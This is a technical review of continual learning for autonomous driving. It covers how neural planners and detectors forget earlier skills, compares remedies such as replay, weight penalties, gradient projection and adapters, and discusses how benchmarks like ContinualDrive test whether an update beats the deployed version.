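μ_new = (1 − ρ) · μ_old + ρ · μ_frame

and the variance in the same way. The number ρ sets the speed of adaptation. All the learned weights stay fixed, and the method needs neither labels nor a store of old images.

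Alemaw chose this approach because retraining on a small, unbalanced set of new images could cause catastrophic forgetting. The thesis concludes that the network adapted without forgetting, but it supports this with plots of reconstruction error and gives no figures for familiar roads after adaptation.

A network with fixed weights can still forget, because it also learned the old statistics. Suppose a signal averages 0.5 on familiar roads and 0.3 in a dark district. With ρ at its common default of 0.1, the stored mean falls to about 0.32 after 22 frames in the dark district. When the vehicle returns to a familiar road, the network starts with the wrong mean and has to adapt again. The thesis uses a variable ρ, which changes how fast the statistics adapt but does not restore the old values. The vehicle could restore them if it saved a copy of the statistics for each kind of environment.

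The method also doesn't add a state. It can make a dark road look more like the training images, but it cannot create a category for a pedestrian. For position, the thesis assumes no measurements are available in the new zones and extrapolates a path from the angles between known clusters. The anomaly signal for the super-states still peaked in the new zones, which suggests the model had not learned what was there.

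Adaptation may also hide a fault. If dirt gradually darkens the lens, the updated statistics can compensate and lower the anomaly signal even though the camera needs cleaning. Alemaw recognises that the software must first determine whether an anomaly reflects new knowledge or a malfunction, but the adaptation rule depends only on the size of the signal.

### Whether separate models prevent forgetting

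Keeping a separate model for each situation protects the old parameters. Training a U-turn model changes none of the patrol model's 115 super-states, and engineers can remove the new model if it performs badly. A single growing network needs more care because an update can overwrite old parameters. In the earlier transition matrix example, the vehicle moved from super-state 7 to super-state 8 on 4 of 40 steps. If an emergency stop adds one transition from super-state 7 to a new state, the probability of moving to super-state 8 falls only from 10% to 9.8%. But if the software recalculates that row from the emergency stop alone, the probability falls to zero and the model loses the normal route. The software therefore has to store the original counts as well as the probabilities.

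Even with separate models, the vehicle can lose an ability if the software selects the wrong model. Suppose the patrol model predicts that iCab will advance 22 cm in the next step, while a new model predicts that it will stay still. If the position sensor has a standard deviation of 5 cm, noise will make the stationary model's prediction closer to the measurement on about 1.4% of steps during normal driving. Over a 4-metre stretch where both models apply, the chance of at least one wrong choice per lap is 22%. Comparing the errors over four steps would make such mistakes very rare if the noise is independent from step to step, but it would delay a correct switch by almost half a second.

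Adding models can also weaken anomaly detection, because the software raises an alarm only if no model fits. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre has a 2% chance of matching any one model by accident. With 50 models and independent matches, there is a 64% chance that at least one fits. The vehicle would have lost much of its ability to notice the danger, even though the patrol model would still have all its old parameters.

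Computation also limits how many models the vehicle can run. If each model needed its own 50-particle position filter and the filters ran one after another, two would take longer than the 110 ms between iCab's measurements. With 5 particles each, 14 filters would fit in that time, but detection would be less accurate. Parallel processors would help, as would running only the models that apply near the vehicle's current position.

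Memory use grows too, especially because these super-states are tied to places. If each stopping state covers 2 metres of road, the vehicle needs 71 of them to recognise an emergency stop anywhere on the 142-metre course. A 1,000 km road network would need 500,000 for this one manoeuvre in one direction of travel. Shaheen and colleagues name uncontrolled growth as the main drawback of methods that add new parts to a neural network for each task, and a bank of probabilistic models has the same problem.

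A single episode may also be too little to define a state, because it gives only one example of how long a stop lasts. After learning from one ten-second stop, the new model would predict that the vehicle leaves after exactly ten seconds, and it could flag a stop as unfamiliar if a pedestrian takes twelve seconds to cross. One recording also can't show whether the vehicle stopped because of the pedestrian, the crossing or the place. Engineers can allow for a wider range of durations from the start, but they need more episodes, ideally from different places, to learn which features define the situation.

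## How neural driving models forget and what reduces it

Most neural networks use the same weights for old and new situations, so an update for snow can also change how the vehicle drives in summer. A probabilistic model can instead store each new situation in its own super-states.

### Why shared weights forget

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It sets the speed for a particular bend, in metres per second:

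speed = w₁ + w₂ · s

Here s is 0 on a dry road and 1 in snow. The right speed is 14 m/s on a dry road and 8 m/s in snow. After training on dry days, the model has w₁ = 14 and w₂ = 0. Engineers then train it only on snow, with squared error as the loss. Both weights affect the speed in snow equally, so training lowers them at the same rate and stops at w₁ = 11 and w₂ = −3. The speed in snow is now correct, but on a dry road the vehicle takes the bend at 11 m/s instead of 14.

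The weights w₁ = 14 and w₂ = −6 would have given the right speed in both conditions. Training did not find them because the snow data contain no information about dry roads.

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A small step of size η on new data changes the old loss by about

−η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the two gradients. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation for Autonomous Driving with the Mixture of Progressive Experts Network*, define a conflict as a negative product g_old · g_new, which means that a step that helps one task harms the other. If the first training step on snow moves the weights to (13, −1), the dry gradient is (−2, 0) and the snow gradient is (8, 8). Their product is −16, so the next step will make the dry speed worse.

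Some conflicts cannot be resolved because the model's inputs do not distinguish the conditions. Without the input s, the model could only choose one speed for both conditions, and the best compromise would be 11 m/s. A lane-keeping model that gets no information about a lane closure has the same problem, and protecting its old weights would not help.

Large networks can forget much more than this small model. Younes, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context*, trained an object detector for roadside cameras to recognise automated shuttles. Before this training, its mean average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections) was 63.7% on the everyday object classes it had already learned. After 100 passes through the new images, it scored 47.4% on shuttles and 0% on the old classes. If the new images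 had labels only for shuttles, every car the detector found would have counted as a mistake during training.

### Replay

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier training into each update:

L = L_new + λ L_stored

The number λ sets how much the stored examples count. For the bend, a few dry examples are enough, because only the weights (14, −6) reduce both losses to zero.

Replay needs storage and extra training. In their comparison of update methods, Li and colleagues stored 512 samples from each completed group of scenarios, which together made up less than 1% of the training data. Replaying them increased the number of samples processed by 19%. Replay freezes no weights, so the whole network can still learn from new data. But if too few samples are stored, the network may memorize them and still forget similar situations.

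A variant called dark experience replay also stores the network's original output for each example and trains the network to keep reproducing it. For a planner that scores many possible paths, this output includes the scores of the rejected paths as well as the score of the best one.

### Learning from a planner's own mistakes

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used both kinds of replay to train a planner on its own failures in simulation. The planner chooses among 4,096 candidate paths, each four seconds long. Each round of learning has four steps:

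1. **Drive.** The planner drives in closed loop through scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.
2. **Find mistakes.** Software collects the four seconds before each collision or departure from the road. It also collects near misses and moments when the planner's decision to wait or go conflicted with the recorded driver's.
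3. **Find corrections.** At each of these moments, the software scores candidate paths for safety, progress and comfort, among other things. It discards the moment if no acceptable path remains.
4. **Train.** The planner learns the new corrections together with up to 4,096 stored ones and some of the original human driving.

The second step goes back to a point before the collision, because at the moment of collision it is too late for a correction. In the third step, similarity to the recorded driver's path makes up 80% of the score if the planner is still close to where the driver was, and 0% if it is far away, since the planner may no longer be able to reach that path.

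The table shows the nuPlan driving score, out of 100, on 272 difficult scenarios.

| Training method | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the recorded driver | 60.7 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Correct mistakes using the recorded driver's path | 60.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| Search for corrections, without replay | 60.7 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Search for corrections, with replay | 60.7 | 71.6 | 80.7 | 83.5 |

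Most of the early gain came from finding good corrections. Replay made almost no difference in the first round, when the memory was still empty, but by the fifth it raised the score by about seven points. Without replay, the score fell from 79.5 to 76.2 in the last round, which is consistent with forgetting. Gong and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

The first round also made the planner overcautious. Its collision score improved from 75.6 to 91.4, but its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. Later rounds recovered most of the lost progress.

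The experiment's main weakness is that the planner practised on the same 272 scenarios used to score it. In tests where the other vehicles could react to it, its score also rose, from 65.3 to 78.4, but the scenarios were still the same. The researchers updated the planner separately on each of the paper's two broader benchmarks, so the results don't show whether a planner corrected on difficult scenarios still handles ordinary ones.

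### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, doesn't need old recordings during an update. It lets every weight change but adds a penalty for changing those that mattered to earlier tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance to that task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance comes from the Fisher information. While the old data are still available, the software measures how strongly the log-probability of the model's answers depends on each weight, then squares these values and averages them over those data.

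In the bend example, w₂ has no effect on a dry road, so its importance is zero. The penalty holds w₁ at 14 while w₂ falls to −6, which is the ideal solution.

The method stores two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, this takes 16 MB for PlanTF, which has about two million weights, but 24 GB for a network with three billion. The method adds little computation beyond measuring each weight's importance after each task.

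The main drawback of elastic weight consolidation is that it reduces the network's ability to learn. Few weights in a real network are as unimportant as w₂ on a dry road, and each new task adds penalties. In the shuttle experiment, the detector trained with this method kept a score of 51.8% on the old classes but reached only 40.3% on shuttles. The importance values also describe the network near its old weights, so they become less accurate as the weights change.

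Distillation penalizes changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. The old network processes the new images, and the new network learns to produce similar outputs for the old classes. This requires running both networks during training. In the experiment by Younes and colleagues, distillation did better on both measures, scoring 59.0% on the old classes and 46.8% on shuttles.

### Projecting the gradient

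Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would increase the old loss. A-GEM, a simplified version of a method called gradient episodic memory, computes an average gradient g_old on stored examples at each step. If the new gradient g conflicts with it, so that g · g_old is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

g′ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

For example, let g be (1, −1) and g_old be (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the planned step would increase the old loss. The formula adds (0, 1) to g, which gives (1, 0). A small step with this gradient leaves the old loss almost unchanged and reduces the new loss half as fast as the planned step would.

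If the new gradient were (0, −1), directly opposite the old one, the projection would leave (0, 0), and the model would learn nothing from that step.

Like replay, A-GEM needs stored examples, and it also needs a second gradient calculation at each step. Other versions store protected directions instead of examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the stored directions took up less than 80 kB per planner because the method protected only small added modules.

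The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps and because common optimizers rescale the gradient for each weight after the projection. Li and colleagues traced one run in which about 10% of the update to part of the added modules fell along the protected directions.

A-GEM also can't protect a model while it fits the old examples perfectly, because the gradient on those examples is then zero. In the bend example, the first step on snow therefore moves the weights from (14, 0) to (13, −1). After that, the projection turns the snow gradient (8, 8) into (0, 8), so w₁ stays at 13. The vehicle ends up 1 m/s too slow on a dry road, compared with 3 m/s without A-GEM.

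### Adapters and experts

The remaining option is to give new knowledge its own weights. An adapter is a small trainable module inside a network whose original weights are frozen. One common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where W is frozen and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain only 32,000.

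Removing an adapter restores the original network exactly, but an active adapter can change how the network responds to old situations. An adapter trained on one condition after another can forget the earlier ones, like any other set of shared weights. Using a separate adapter for each condition avoids this but takes more memory, and the system has to choose the right one.

Younes and colleagues instead kept a frozen copy of the part of the detector that recognises the old classes and added a trainable branch for shuttles. This detector scored 62.6% on the old classes and 47.3% on shuttles, the best balance in their comparison. These scores come from still images, and the detector did not control a vehicle.

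The Mixture of Progressive Experts (MoPE) network of Cui and colleagues applies the same idea to driving. It adds a branch, called an expert, for each new task and freezes the earlier ones. The new branch can use the internal signals of the old branches, and a gating network sets how much each expert contributes to steering and acceleration.

The researchers trained the network in the MetaDrive simulator on intersections, then sharp curves, then roundabouts. The training examples came from separate driving programs that had learned by trial and error. The table shows the network's success rates in closed-loop simulation after training on all three.

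| Method | Intersection | Curve | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 89.6% | 99.0% | 79.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 95.6% | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Separate output layers (OWL) | 96.8% | 98.7% | 55.5% |
| MoPE | 96.4% | 99.4% | 84.2% |

The roundabout was the last task, so the 15.5% for elastic weight consolidation reflects a failure to learn, not forgetting. The penalty preserved the model's performance at intersections but left it too little freedom to learn roundabouts, the hardest task. With replay, the model learned roundabouts fairly well but lost some of its ability at intersections.

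MoPE also trains each new branch on some old data, so its results show the combined effect of experts and replay. In another test, on simulated urban traffic, the gating network gave the second expert a weight of about 2% and the third about 0.2%. Cui and colleagues interpret these low weights as a sign that the two experts are used only in rare, dangerous cases. But a weight of 0.2% could mean that the third expert has full control in one situation in 500 or a negligible influence in all of them, and only the first would support their interpretation.

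The network keeps growing, as a bank of probabilistic models does. Each new branch connects to all earlier ones, so 3 branches need 3 sets of connections and 20 branches need 190.

### Learning without task boundaries

In the MoPE experiments, the researchers decided when one task ended and the next began. A vehicle gets no such signal when rain gradually turns to snow. According to *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), the vast majority of continual learning methods assume clear boundaries between tasks and rely on them to determine what to preserve. Elastic weight consolidation stores the old weights at a boundary, and an expandable network adds a branch at one.

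*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes between giving a system a task's identity, which can guide which behaviour to use, and giving it a task boundary, which can signal when to consolidate what it has learned. MoPE's gating network chooses among experts by itself, but its training still depends on boundaries.

A vehicle could try to find the boundaries between conditions from its own prediction errors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) connects this problem to measuring uncertainty and detecting inputs unlike the training data. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes recent work that uses statistical tests to infer changes as they happen. But if the system added a branch after every alarm, 33 false alarms an hour would leave it with 264 unnecessary branches after eight hours.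 Waiting for more evidence would reduce this number, but the system would meanwhile treat the new condition as part of the old one.

Some replay methods don't need marked boundaries between driving conditions. Reservoir sampling, for example, fills a memory with the first M samples, then stores the j-th sample with probability M/j, replacing a randomly chosen one. After n samples, each has the same chance, M/n, of being in the memory, no matter when conditions changed. However, a rare condition gets only a small share of the memory, about 20 of 2,000 samples if it makes up 1% of the data.

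*H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses reservoir sampling for only half of the memory and selects the other half for variety. If a stored sample produces nearly the same gradient as others, it probably teaches the network the same thing, so H2C is more likely to replace it. H2C also stores the network's original outputs, as dark experience replay does.

The test of H2C used a network that predicts where a vehicle will be in three seconds. The network learned from recordings of eight traffic scenes in the United States, China and Germany, one scene after another, and used each new sample only once. The memory held 2,000 samples, or 0.8% of the training data. The table shows the distance between the vehicle's true position and the closest of six predictions.

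| Method | Boundaries given | Mean error | Increase on earlier scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 2.35 m | 1.65 m |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | Yes | 1.01 m | 0.18 m |
| DER (random replay with stored outputs) | No | 1.33 m | 0.52 m |
| GSS (replay of varied samples) | No | 1.12 m | 0.32 m |
| H2C | No | 0.91 m | 0.13 m |
| Training on all scenes together | Not needed | 0.84 m | – |

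In four such sequences of five to eight scenes, the miss rate (the share of predictions too far from the true position) rose by an average of 22.7 percentage points less with H2C than without it. Distance error rose by an average of about 1.3 m less. The paper gives this average as 5.26 m, which is the sum over the four sequences.

In the three shorter sequences, H2C had a lower error than a model trained on all scenes together. This doesn't show that replay is better than full retraining, because the joint training also used each sample only once, whereas full retraining would normally pass through the data many times.

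DER, which replays past samples at random, handled uneven data poorly. The second scene supplied twice as many samples as the first. After training on the third, the miss rate with DER had risen by 37.6 points on the first scene and 12.8 on the second. With H2C, it rose by about one point on each. Part of the difference under DER may be because the network had more time to forget the first scene.

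H2C was not given the boundaries between tasks, but the scenes still arrived in separate blocks. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses a more realistic test in which one task gradually blends into the next. The H2C results also come from recorded data, so they do not show whether better predictions would lead to better driving.

### Whether large models need fewer updates

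The internet images and text used to train large models include many things that are rare in driving data, such as a sofa in the road. Fewer situations should therefore be new to such a model, so it should need fewer updates and have fewer chances to forget. Each update might also cause less forgetting if the model can reuse what it has already learned.

The best evidence for reduced forgetting comes from simulated robot arms. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained models on ten tasks in sequence. When the training included 20% of each old task's data as stored examples, the success rate of GR00T N1.5, a large pretrained model, fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 24.5 points for a small model trained from scratch. With only 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost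 about 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

Pretrained models still needed replay, however. On one set of tasks, GR00T N1.5 lost 75 points without replay and 77 with elastic weight consolidation, but less than one point with replay. A few further training steps could restore lost skills, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the network. This extra training would help engineers repair a model, but it would not help a vehicle that needs the skill immediately.

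In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much general ability vision-language models lose when fine-tuned on driving data. They asked each model to name the important objects in 1,000 images of unusual road scenes. A language model compared the answers with a checked list and gave full, half or no credit for each object. Their retention rate is the score after fine-tuning divided by the score before.

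Mao and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the Driving Expert Adapter. It keeps the original model frozen and selects learned prompts (extra input vectors) for each question. A gating network then combines several LoRA experts according to the scene. The table compares the adapter with other ways of training the same three-billion-weight model.

| Training method | Important objects | Retention | Traffic questions |
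|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36.8 | 100% | 28.7 |
| All weights | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| One LoRA adapter | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Experts without learned prompts | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

The Driving Expert Adapter did best on traffic questions and retained the most, but still lost about a fifth of the original score for naming objects. The single LoRA adapter lost as much as full fine-tuning, even though it left the original weights unchanged. Freezing the weights therefore preserves the old model, but an active adapter can still change how it behaves. A vehicle could run the original model alongside the adapted one to look for unusual objects, but this would take more computation.

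Varied training data may also reduce forgetting. Four published driving models fine-tuned on a single dataset retained 32% to 54%, while two versions of a model trained on 13 datasets retained 71% and 74%. The models started from different base models, so the variety of data may not explain the whole difference.

The test used still images and written answers, so it did not measure driving. The question was open-ended, so a fine-tuned model might have left out objects that it could still recognise. But some losses affected planned paths. In one example from Mao and colleagues, a fine-tuned model overlooked kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

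Replay is harder to use against this kind of forgetting. A driving company can store examples from its own earlier updates, but it usually doesn't have the data that gave the base model its general knowledge. It could instead collect general images and train the updated model to give the same answers to them as the base model, but this would protect only the knowledge those images test.

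## Testing whether an update improved the vehicle

Studies of continual learning usually measure how much a model forgets of what it learned in earlier updates, but a company deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether the new version drives better than the one in service. Low forgetting doesn't establish this, because an update can immediately worsen the vehicle's response to a situation, and later updates can preserve that worse response.

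### What to compare the update with

ContinualDrive, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, separates these two questions by testing a planner before, during and after its seven updates, one for each group of scenarios. Let Q(i, j) be the planner's score on group j after update i, with the groups numbered in training order. Q(0, j) is the deployed checkpoint's score on group j, and Q(j, j) is the score just after training on that group.

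| Measure | Calculation for group j |
|---|---|
| Backward transfer | Q(7, j) − Q(j, j) |
| Forgetting | Best score from update j onwards, minus Q(7, j) |
| Change at learning time | Q(j, j) − Q(0, j) |
| Change from the deployed checkpoint | Q(7, j) − Q(0, j) |

Li and colleagues average backward transfer and forgetting over the first six groups, because no update follows the seventh. They average the other two measures over all seven.

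The change from the deployed checkpoint has two parts:

Q(7, j) − Q(0, j) = [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)] + [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)]

For the seventh group, the last bracket is zero. For the other six, these brackets add up to six times the backward transfer. Dividing by seven gives

**final change = change at learning time + 6/7 × backward transfer**

Suppose each group's score just after training on that group is 0.15 below the deployed checkpoint's, and backward transfer is zero. The final change is −0.15 + 6/7 × 0 = −0.15, a drop that measuring backward transfer alone would not reveal. If backward transfer were −0.07, the final change would be −0.15 + 6/7 × (−0.07) = −0.21.

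An average pass rate can also hide changes in individual scenarios. If an update fixes ten scenarios and breaks ten others, the pass rate stays the same, but the vehicle now fails ten scenarios that the deployed version passed. Each of these new failures is called a negative flip.

### How ContinualDrive works

The benchmark uses nuPlan's recordings of real driving. Its two planners are PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. Both planners receive the positions of surrounding objects, a map and the route.

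The seven groups cover starting at traffic lights, following a lane, hard cornering, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, pick-up areas and standing in traffic. They contain 413,939 training samples in total, with between 11,282 and 100,000 in each group. An eighth group, high-speed driving, appears only in the tests, to check whether updates damage an ability they don't train.

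Li and colleagues compared four ways of updating each of two planners: changing all the weights, training adapters, training adapters with replay, and training adapters with gradient projection. They ran each method three times per planner, twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs.

The closed-loop panel has 64 scenarios of 20 seconds each, eight from each of the eight groups, and 56 of them come from the seven groups used in the updates. In one version of each test, other road users repeat their recorded movements, while in another, the other vehicles react to the planner through a simple car-following rule. The driving score runs from 0 to 1. To pass a scenario, the planner must avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area, travel in the right direction, and make at least 20% of the expected progress.

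### No measurable gain over the deployed version

An update counts as measurably better if the 95% confidence interval for its change from the deployed checkpoint lies entirely above zero. None of the 96 intervals met this criterion, with each of the 24 runs tested on two measures (driving score and pass rate) in two kinds of traffic.

The table shows results from the main run with recorded traffic. "Broken" counts negative flips, and "fixed" counts scenarios that only the updated version passed.

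| Version | PlanTF score | Broken / fixed | Diffusion Planner score | Broken / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed checkpoint | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Plain adapters made both planners worse, but for different reasons. PlanTF's score fell by an average of 0.172 at learning time and was down 0.150 at the end. By the formula above, its backward transfer was therefore slightly positive, at about +0.03, and it would have passed a standard test of forgetting. Diffusion Planner lost only 0.062 at learning time but 0.505 by the end, so nearly all of its decline came from forgetting. Replay prevented that decline, leaving a final score of 0.828, statistically indistinguishable from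 the original 0.823.

Across all 12 PlanTF runs, backward transfer in the driving score was −0.007, close to zero, while the final change was −0.135. Many individual scenario results changed even though the average was stable. Between learning each group and the end of the run, the planners lost 116 passes on earlier groups and gained 117.

Some flips come from chance in training. Two PlanTF or Diffusion Planner runs that used the same method and order but different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Engineers can use McNemar's test to check whether an update broke significantly more scenarios than it fixed. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven, which is about 0.3% of the time for 19 to 4 and 42% for 9 to 5. Even if the split could be due to chance, engineers should still examine each broken scenario, since one might involve a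 pedestrian.

The core panel is too small to rule out a modest improvement. With 56 scenarios, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change were at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would take about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner, because halving the detectable change requires four times as many scenarios.

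Li and colleagues therefore expanded the panel to 720 scenarios, 90 per group, and retested the final planners from the eight main runs. All eight scored below their deployed checkpoints. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 before the updates. These results have no confidence intervals, but they make it less likely that a real gain went undetected on the small panel.

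Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss. It raised PlanTF's score from 0.258 to 0.480 when all the weights could change, and Diffusion Planner's from 0.318 to 0.822 with adapters, but both scores were still below those of the deployed planners. Forgetting therefore explains much of the decline, but not why the new data didn't improve the planners.

One possible reason is that the updates only copied recorded driving, whereas Gong et al. and Ren et al. improved their planners by training on corrected mistakes and takeovers. ContinualDrive is therefore evidence only against updating planners by copying recorded driving.

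### Open-loop error can favour a worse planner

The open-loop test measures the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The updated PlanTF did better than the deployed version on this measure in 6 of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop score was lower in all 12. In the main run with replay, its open-loop error improved from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while its closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

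Such disagreements can occur because an open-loop test starts every plan from a position the recorded driver reached. If a planner drifts 10 cm to the left every second, it is never more than 10 cm off in an open-loop test of one-second plans. In a closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one ended, so the vehicle is a metre off course after ten seconds. A distance score also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, since a metre of extra progress on an empty road counts the same as a metre into a pedestrian's path.

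The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. After PlanTF's adapters trained on the last group of scenarios, which involved standing in traffic, the planned paths for the other groups were on average 1.56 metres further from the recordings than before. But in closed loop, the planner passed 13 more of those groups' 48 scenarios and still passed all the ones it had passed before.

Open-loop tests are still useful as a quick warning, because they detected all four runs in which Diffusion Planner's performance collapsed. But a company using them to approve releases would have approved half of the PlanTF runs. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared offline errors with driving in several simulated towns and found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had. It proposes giving more weight to errors when the model is uncertain, which would help with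 rare or difficult events but could miss errors the model makes confidently.

### The order of updates

Task order affected the comparison between methods much more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues made 54 pairwise comparisons of methods for each planner. Changing only the seed reversed 3 of them for Diffusion Planner and 1 for PlanTF. Reversing the task order changed the outcome of another 26 for Diffusion Planner and 15 for PlanTF.

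Most of this effect in Diffusion Planner came from the group of vehicles standing in traffic. Training plain adapters on this group increased the average path error on the other six groups by 8 to 10 metres, wherever it came in the sequence. The planner's final driving score was 0.318 in the main order, where this group came last and no later update could repair the damage, and 0.776 in reverse order, where it came first. Replay's lead over plain adapters was therefore 0.51 in the main order but only 0.01 in reverse.

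Testing only the final version can miss such a collapse. In a third order, where this group came fourth, the next update undid most of the damage, and plain adapters finished only 0.046 behind replay. But if the company had released every update, passengers would have travelled with the collapsed version until the next one arrived. When every version goes into service, the worst score in a sequence matters as much as the last.

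### Limits of the benchmark

ContinualDrive does not order its simulated updates by when the driving took place, so the benchmark cannot measure how a planner performs as a city changes over months. Its training data also include no recordings from vehicles driven by the tested planners.

The group names are approximate. In five of the seven groups, less than 5% of the training samples are of the type in the name. The pick-up group's training samples all come from car parks, while its tests mostly use real pick-up areas. A poor score on that group could therefore mean that car-park driving does not transfer well to pick-up areas, even if the planner learned its training data.

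Each test lasts 20 seconds, which leaves little time for a mistake to affect later traffic. The planners receive accurate object data, so the benchmark does not test perception. An update that made a camera model fail to detect cyclists would not change the results.

Li and colleagues trained PlanTF's deployed checkpoint themselves, on 300,000 samples from three kinds of scenario, rather than using a commercial system. For Diffusion Planner, they started from its developers' published weights, which are averaged over many training steps, but did not average the weights when they updated the model. They acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the collapse.

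The switch from averaged weights also complicates the test on high-speed driving. With replay, Diffusion Planner's path error on that test rose from 4.70 to 7.92 metres, although forgetting on the updated groups was small. More than half of the increase appeared after the first update, when the switch also took effect. Backward transfer does not measure the effect of either the updates or the switch on high-speed driving, because that group was never part of the training sequence.

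### Three other test protocols

In *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (2024), Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues trained a camera-based planner, ∞-Driver, on ten cities in sequence. A second model estimated each vehicle's path from the video, so the planner could learn without human labels. The main tests were open-loop.

Besides average error and forgetting, the ∞-Driver tests measured intransigence, which is how much worse the planner is on the newest city than a model trained with labels on everything so far. When ∞-Driver kept 9,000 images in memory, forgetting raised its error by only 0.03 metres, but its error on the newest city was 0.30 metres higher than that of the fully trained model.

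The *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* adds a closed-loop test in CARLA. The researchers trained the planner in simulated towns and tested it in four unfamiliar ones. It succeeded on 21% of routes, compared with 7% to 13% for three other methods. The method with the lowest success rate had been second best in the ten-city test with the largest memory. The two tests used different training data, but this drop in ranking is another sign that a small path error does not guarantee good driving.

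*Deconfounded Lifelong Learning for Autonomous Driving via Dynamic Knowledge Spaces* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses closed-loop driving as its main test. Its planner, DeLL, stores groups of driving situations and can add new groups using a form of the Chinese restaurant process. In CARLA, DeLL learned emergency braking, traffic signs, merging, overtaking and giving way, in that order.

After learning the five tasks in sequence, DeLL succeeded on 42.7% of all routes, compared with 30.0% for TF++, the planner it is based on. When trained on all five tasks together, DeLL reached 68.6% and TF++ reached 67.3%. DeLL therefore forgot less than TF++, but its success rate was still 25.9 percentage points lower than with joint training. The last update was for giving way, but both planners succeeded on 50% of the giving-way routes before and after it, and their overall success rates fell.

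Measured forgetting also depends on which earlier score is used as the baseline. TF++'s success rate at emergency braking was 40.0% just after it learned that task, 83.3% after it learned the traffic-sign task, and 26.7% at the end. In relative terms, the final score was 33% lower than the first score but 68% lower than the best one.

Du and colleagues use "backward transfer" to mean the average success rate on earlier tasks, rather than the change in that rate. They report 79.6% for DeLL and 52.8% for TF++. But applying their formula to their published success rates gives about 62% and 54%, which reduces DeLL's advantage from about 27 percentage points to about 8.

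CLAD, a benchmark from 2023, follows real chronological order, unlike ContinualDrive. It divides labelled road images into six tasks covering three days and three nights, and tests the model after each task, according to *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (2024). CLAD's classification test crops individual objects from the images and shrinks them to 32 × 32 pixels, according to *AR-TTA* (2023). This test can show whether learning at night makes a model worse at recognising pedestrians by day, but not whether the vehicle would hit a pedestrian.

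| Protocol | What learns | Sequence | Main test | Compares with deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContinualDrive | Planner using object positions | Seven scenario groups | Closed and open loop | Yes |
| ∞-Driver | Planner using camera images | Ten cities | Open loop | No |
| DeLL | Planner using camera and lidar | Five driving tasks | Closed loop | No |
| CLAD | Object recognition | Three days and three nights | Labelled images | No |

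None of the four evaluates a complete vehicle, in which a change in perception can affect the planner. A company could combine their strengths by updating the whole system in chronological order and comparing each version with the one in service in closed-loop tests.

### Regression suites, shadow running and staged release

A regression suite is a set of scenarios that every candidate version must run before release. Engineers can add a scenario after each failure on the road to keep later updates from reintroducing it. The suite is good at finding negative flips, but only in situations someone has thought to include.

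Repeated use also makes a suite less reliable. Suppose engineers test 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the deployed version and pick the one with the highest score. On a panel as precise as ContinualDrive's core panel, with independent errors, the winner would appear about 0.07 to 0.11 better by chance. Retesting it on scenarios not used in training or selection would usually show that the gain was not real.

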